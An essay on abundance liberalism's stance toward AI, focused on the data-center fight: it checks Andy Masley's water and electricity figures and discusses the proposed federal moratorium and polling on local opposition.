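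That explanation doesn't account well for why a believer in abundance would fear superintelligence, though it may fit some supporters of a ban. Matthew Yglesias has argued for over 15 years for letting people build more housing, and he is not squeamish about disruption. Yet he has taken AI risk seriously since at least March 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. That month, he invited the journalist Kelsey Piper onto his podcast to make the case for AI safety. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) admitted that he had barely reacted when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. He had been hearing such warnings for so long that he failed to see how big the story would become.

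The argument for growth can support either side here. Johnson values growth because it brings longer lives, safer childhoods and more freedom, and these benefits build up over decades. Anyone who thinks superintelligence has even a few percent chance of killing everyone should hesitate to risk the whole future to get there sooner. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will see a ban as an enormous loss of medicine and wealth. The length of the ban also matters a great deal, because a short pause gives up only a few years of benefits, while a permanent ban gives up whatever superintelligence might have done for people, even if researchers later learn to make it safe. An abundance liberal could therefore consistently support a pause and oppose Sanders's bill.

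Critics on the left make almost the opposite complaint to Pethokoukis. In The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis argues that the movement is too close to the AI industry. One example is Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before launching a centrist political group that aligned itself with abundance. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits the pro-abundance magazine The Argument, replied that AI companies have little trouble building data centers and don't need a movement to help them. Gyauch-Lewis answered, in a piece published by the Revolving Door Project, that this didn't contradict the original point. It doesn't really, because a company may want political allies for reasons other than building permits, such as defeating the next RAISE Act. But a lobbyist's career doesn't show that the movement's ideas are wrong, or that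 Johnson takes his positions for money.

Johnson doesn't appear to have publicly taken a side on superintelligence. His alliances push him toward different positions. On the Cato Institute podcast, the law professor Ilya Somin named Sanders among the shared enemies of libertarians and abundance liberals, and Johnson agreed that there was a common enemy on the hard left. He then urged libertarians to register as Democrats and help pro-market candidates win primaries. Later in the episode, Bourne told Somin that libertarians approach regulation with a presumption in favor of liberty. Most libertarians who accept Johnson's invitation will probably side with Pethokoukis, and quite a few would have voted against Bores.

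## Data centers, energy and the case for building

Data centers are buildings full of computers that train AI models and run both those models and most other online services. The fight over them is the AI issue closest to Johnson's usual politics, because his movement has long argued with people who don't want things built near them. On May 8, 2026, he devoted an episode of the New Liberal Podcast to the data center fight, with Andy Masley as his guest.

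The Center for New Liberalism's episode announcement, *How Worried Are you About Data Centers?*, mentions "scary stories" about data centers stealing land, consuming water and making people sick. According to the announcement, the episode will explain what is real, what is "fake news", why people fall for misinformation and what Masley does worry about. The wording is the Center's, and Johnson seems to have written little or nothing about data centers under his own name, so the announcement suggests which way he leans but not how strongly.

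Masley is an independent writer who studied physics and philosophy and has cared about climate change since his teens. In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), a podcast interview from July, he said he started writing about AI's energy use because people at parties kept scolding him for using ChatGPT. His blog had about 50 loyal readers, but his post on the subject became popular within a day or two. The post was full of graphs and comparisons with recycling, so its popularity is some evidence against Johnson's theory that calm, nuanced posts get very few likes.

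According to Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supports Masley. Undark (2025) reported that the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, had approvingly retweeted one of his posts. The same article covered a letter from more than 230 environmental groups warning Congress about data centers. Masley's philanthropic support and industry approval are reasons to check his numbers, which is easy to do.

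### What Masley rejects and what he grants

Masley's main complaint is that reporters print huge numbers without saying what else uses as much. Millions of gallons of water a day sounds terrible compared with what a person drinks, but fairly ordinary compared with what a farm or a car factory uses. He thinks a city planner would want the comparison with the farm or factory.

Masley's best-known correction was to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which said that a data center in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. He worked backward and found that this implied each resident used about two milliliters a day. Hao had asked the city for its water use in liters, but the city had apparently sent a figure in cubic meters, which are a thousand times larger. The mistake began with that unlabeled number in an email, not on social media. Hao had also assumed that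 the data center would draw water at its maximum rate all year, which Masley thinks inflated the total by another four or five times. Her publisher issued a correction. Masley now puts the share at 10 to 20 percent of the city's use, although his two corrections give 20 to 25 percent. Either is enough for residents to object to.

Willison quotes Masley's point that farmers sold an area of farmland the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and grew more food than ever on the rest. That area is 77 times the size of all data center property in 2028. Data center property would then cover about 1,350 square miles, somewhat more than Rhode Island's land area.

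Masley concedes more on health and noise. He agrees with critics that Elon Musk's data center added an unacceptable amount of air pollution to poor communities that already had too much. He also cites Ashburn, Virginia, where a data center's gas turbines are very loud. A low, constant hum carries a long way and often falls below the level cities regulate, and he admits that living with one would drive him crazy. He blames local governments for such cases because they could write better rules. He doesn't think a few bad cases justify stopping hundreds of other projects.

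Johnson's favorite evidence for building is Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data center capacity than anywhere else in the world. By his figures, data centers use about 10 percent of the county's water and 3 percent of its land, and pay about $1.3 billion a year in taxes, around half the county's tax base. Bateman pointed out that the county is still full of signs opposing them. Everyone in Loudoun benefits from the tax money, but only some residents hear the noise, and those who can't sleep may not care that their property taxes are a few thousand dollars lower.

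### Checking the water figures

Willison (2025), in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that American data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, while the whole country consumed about 132 billion. The data centers' share was therefore 0.15 to 0.19 percent, which Masley rounds to 0.2. Even if they used three times as much as that, their share would be only about half a percent.

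In the same post, Masley says the average American's way of life takes 422 gallons of water a day, and that AI data centers used as much in 2023 as 25,000 Americans. That is about 10.5 million gallons a day, so his comparison depends on assigning AI only about 5 percent of his total for all data centers. All data centers together used as much as half a million Americans, which is still small for a country of more than 330 million. But 2023 was the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so neither figure is much use for judging the data centers people are fighting over now.

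His claim about personal use holds up better. According to a once-popular statistic, each chatbot prompt used a bottle of water. Masley says the researcher behind it now accepts a figure about 30 times lower, or 17 milliliters for a half-liter bottle. One percent of a daily water footprint of 422 gallons is about 16 liters, so you would have to send about 950 prompts a day to raise your footprint by that much. Masley's own estimate is 200 to 1,000.

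None of this shows whether a particular town has enough water. Masley accepts that data centers use a very large share of the water in a few regions, and in *The AI water issue is fake* he doesn't deny that they can cause problems or need careful planning. He knows of one place, in Georgia, where they have raised water bills. Residents there paid for a treatment plant that the area would otherwise have needed a few years later.

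### Electricity bills

Masley is less dismissive about electricity, and he acknowledges "very real problems" there in his water post. Part of a household's electricity bill pays for its share of the grid. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells 100 million units of power, so the grid costs $1 a unit. A data center then buys another 25 million units. If serving it adds $10 million a year to the cost of the grid, the cost per unit falls to 88 cents and everyone gains. If serving it adds $50 million, the cost per unit rises to $1.20, and households pay more unless regulators charge the data center for the difference.

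According to Masley, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study comparing states found that residential bills rose least in those that added the most data center capacity. That would be expected if data centers spread the cost of the grid over more customers. But developers also look for states with cheap and plentiful power, which could produce the same pattern even if data centers did nothing to hold prices down. Bills could also have jumped in some towns even where the state average rose little.

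The evidence of harm is mostly local. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* warns that connecting a data center in one town can raise bills for every customer in the utility's service region. An Indiana consumer advocate told Fortune (2025) that residents across the state had "buried" his group in calls, and that he had never seen such anger in decades of work on energy. Bills have been rising everywhere, so the calls don't prove that data centers caused the increases.

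Masley acknowledges that data centers have raised electricity bills a little in some regions, and suggests that an extra dollar a month might be worth it for the tax revenue. That is a good deal for people in a county that gets the revenue, but a utility can serve many counties, so some customers could pay the extra dollar without benefiting from the revenue.

### How much of Johnson's case for building is about AI

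Johnson's general case for building is much better documented than his interest in data centers. *Neither Trump Nor Democrats Care About American Prosperity*, his early 2025 essay in The UnPopulist, blames America's scarcity of housing, clean energy and transit on the country's own policies. He points to a $42 billion rural broadband program that passed in 2021 and had connected nobody by January 2025. He adds that owners in Maui had rebuilt three of 2,000 burned homes 18 months after the fires.

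The essay never mentions AI. Johnson comes closest when he criticizes Donald Trump for opposing port automation and preferring manual labor to more efficient machines. This suggests how he would answer someone who wanted to stop AI to protect jobs, though port automation threatens far fewer occupations than AI does.

The June 2025 newsletter issue in which Johnson promised a "grim AI future" is weak evidence that he links AI to abundance. He titled it "Fighting About Abundance", and the subtitle mentions AI only after the word "Plus!", so AI was probably a separate item. He also recorded a solo podcast on the quarrel over the book. The Center for New Liberalism's announcement, *What We Fight About When We Fight About Abundance*, says he would go through the rival camps and explain why some Democrats seem to hate the idea, but it doesn't mention AI.

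Johnson's interviews on energy are more closely related to data centers, which need power plants and transmission lines. In February 2025 he talked to Elan Sykes, who directs energy and climate policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, the think tank that once housed Johnson's group. Center for New Liberalism's *A Pragmatic Energy Policy Ft. Elan Sykes* lists the subjects as expanding the grid, lowering bills and achieving clean, abundant energy. Sykes returned after Trump signed the Republican budget bill to argue that it would make energy more expensive and dirtier.

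Johnson also interviewed Congressman Josh Harder, a California Democrat, about building more housing, infrastructure and energy. Harder co-chairs the Build America Caucus, a bipartisan group of 43 members of Congress that pushes for faster permits, and in September 2026 he celebrated a Senate deal on permitting. Faster permits for power lines would help data centers as much as neighborhoods, but that connection doesn't appear in the announcements for the Sykes and Harder episodes.

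Other abundance groups do link abundance to the AI buildout. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of the movement, notes that Inclusive Abundance made the buildout one of its five core pillars. The person who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan was also a featured speaker at the Abundance 2025 conference. Johnson doesn't appear to have linked the two as closely.

Johnson's argument about housing also applies imperfectly to data centers. Neighbors who block an apartment building keep out people who want to live in the town, while those who block a data center mostly limit computing for customers elsewhere and can still use chatbots that run in another county. The town gives up tax revenue, as it is entitled to do. But if every town refuses, the country gets less computing than people want, which is the same collective failure Johnson sees in housing.

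### The proposed moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. The bill would halt construction of all new data centers above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before*, a hostile opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Twenty megawatts is roughly the average power use of 16,000 American homes, so the bill would spare small server buildings.

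The bill's sponsors have reasons that go beyond water. National Review's *How the Left Convinced Americans That AI Data Centers Are the Root* quotes Ocasio-Cortez's demand for a framework to address "the existential harm AI poses to our society". A Demand Progress petition against data centers quotes Sanders's objection to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy and democracy. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* describes the bill's purpose as allowing time for research and public input. Someone could accept all of Masley's numbers and still support the bill for any of these reasons.

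The AI Now Institute argues for a national pause because local ones push the problem into neighboring areas. After a project met resistance in Memphis, its developer moved it across the state line. By the same logic, a national ban could push construction abroad, where American regulators would have less control over it.

A moratorium has a practical appeal for people who want to control AI, because Congress can count buildings and megawatts more easily than it can judge what a model might do. But a limit based only on electricity wouldn't distinguish a chatbot company from a bank, and Masley notes that American data centers mostly served the ordinary internet in 2023. The pause could also last for years, because ending it would depend on Congress agreeing on an AI law.

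New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, which argues that such pauses can succeed only if they include gathering data and working with residents. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) reports that the New York moratorium lasts a year and covers permits for the largest facilities. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott froze approvals for new grid connections until the state completes an audit.

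Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has offered faster permits and tax incentives to developers who meet certain standards. The state House voted 134 to 68 to write the standards into law, but the Senate didn't act. Shapiro's plan seems natural for an abundance liberal because it lets companies build quickly if they meet the public's terms, but whether it would satisfy voters depends on what they are angry about.

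### What the opponents want

Opposition to data centers is broad. Gallup found in March 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed data center construction in their area, according to The American Spectator's *The Backyard Problem of Data Centers*. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Truth on the Market, 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. The New Republic reports a survey by the news site Heatmap in which opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats.

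Opposition to data centers stalled or blocked at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. In June, Utah's longtime state senate president, J. Stuart Adams, lost a Republican primary, which The New Republic counts as part of the backlash. One primary is thin evidence, but it shows that the issue can't be dismissed as a Democratic cause. James Fishback, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida, complained that companies were building data centers in farming communities and never next door to Mar-a-Lago.

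Commentators disagree about what causes the backlash against data centers. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, argues that skeptics are worried about local impacts rather than AI. If so, better noise rules and fair electricity rates should calm many of them. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the land-use fights as a proxy for anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life, which noise rules would not resolve.

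The polling partly supports each side. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The American Spectator, 77 percent worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, which fits Yglesias's reading. But higher bills and turbine noise affect Republicans and Democrats alike, so local impacts can't easily explain the 32-point gap between the parties in Heatmap's survey. The New Republic notes that opposition to nuclear plants peaked at 63 percent in one of Gallup's long-running surveys. Few people can think a data center is more dangerous than a reactor, so dislike of AI or the companies behind it is probably adding to the opposition to data centers.

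Another reading is that people mainly want a say. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* argues that farmers, Republican legislators and left-wing activists agree on little except that the people who live with a decision should make it. That principle would count against both a federal ban and a federal law forcing towns to accept data centers. It also directly challenges Johnson's movement, which wants to weaken local vetoes over housing.

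Some critics of AI companies think data centers are the wrong target. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that local concerns are legitimate but worry that the focus on buildings distracts from the companies' concentrated power and political influence. A company that pays for its own power lines and muffles its turbines would still have that influence.

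Masley would rather have that argument openly. He told Bateman that AI labs do behave as if they had imperial ambitions, and that he doesn't object to people who hate AI and want others to use it less. He objects when they present a moral judgment about AI as a fact about the climate. He imagined Catholic environmentalists discovering that Protestant churches waste a lot of energy and demanding that they close. The dispute would be about religion even if the energy figures were accurate.
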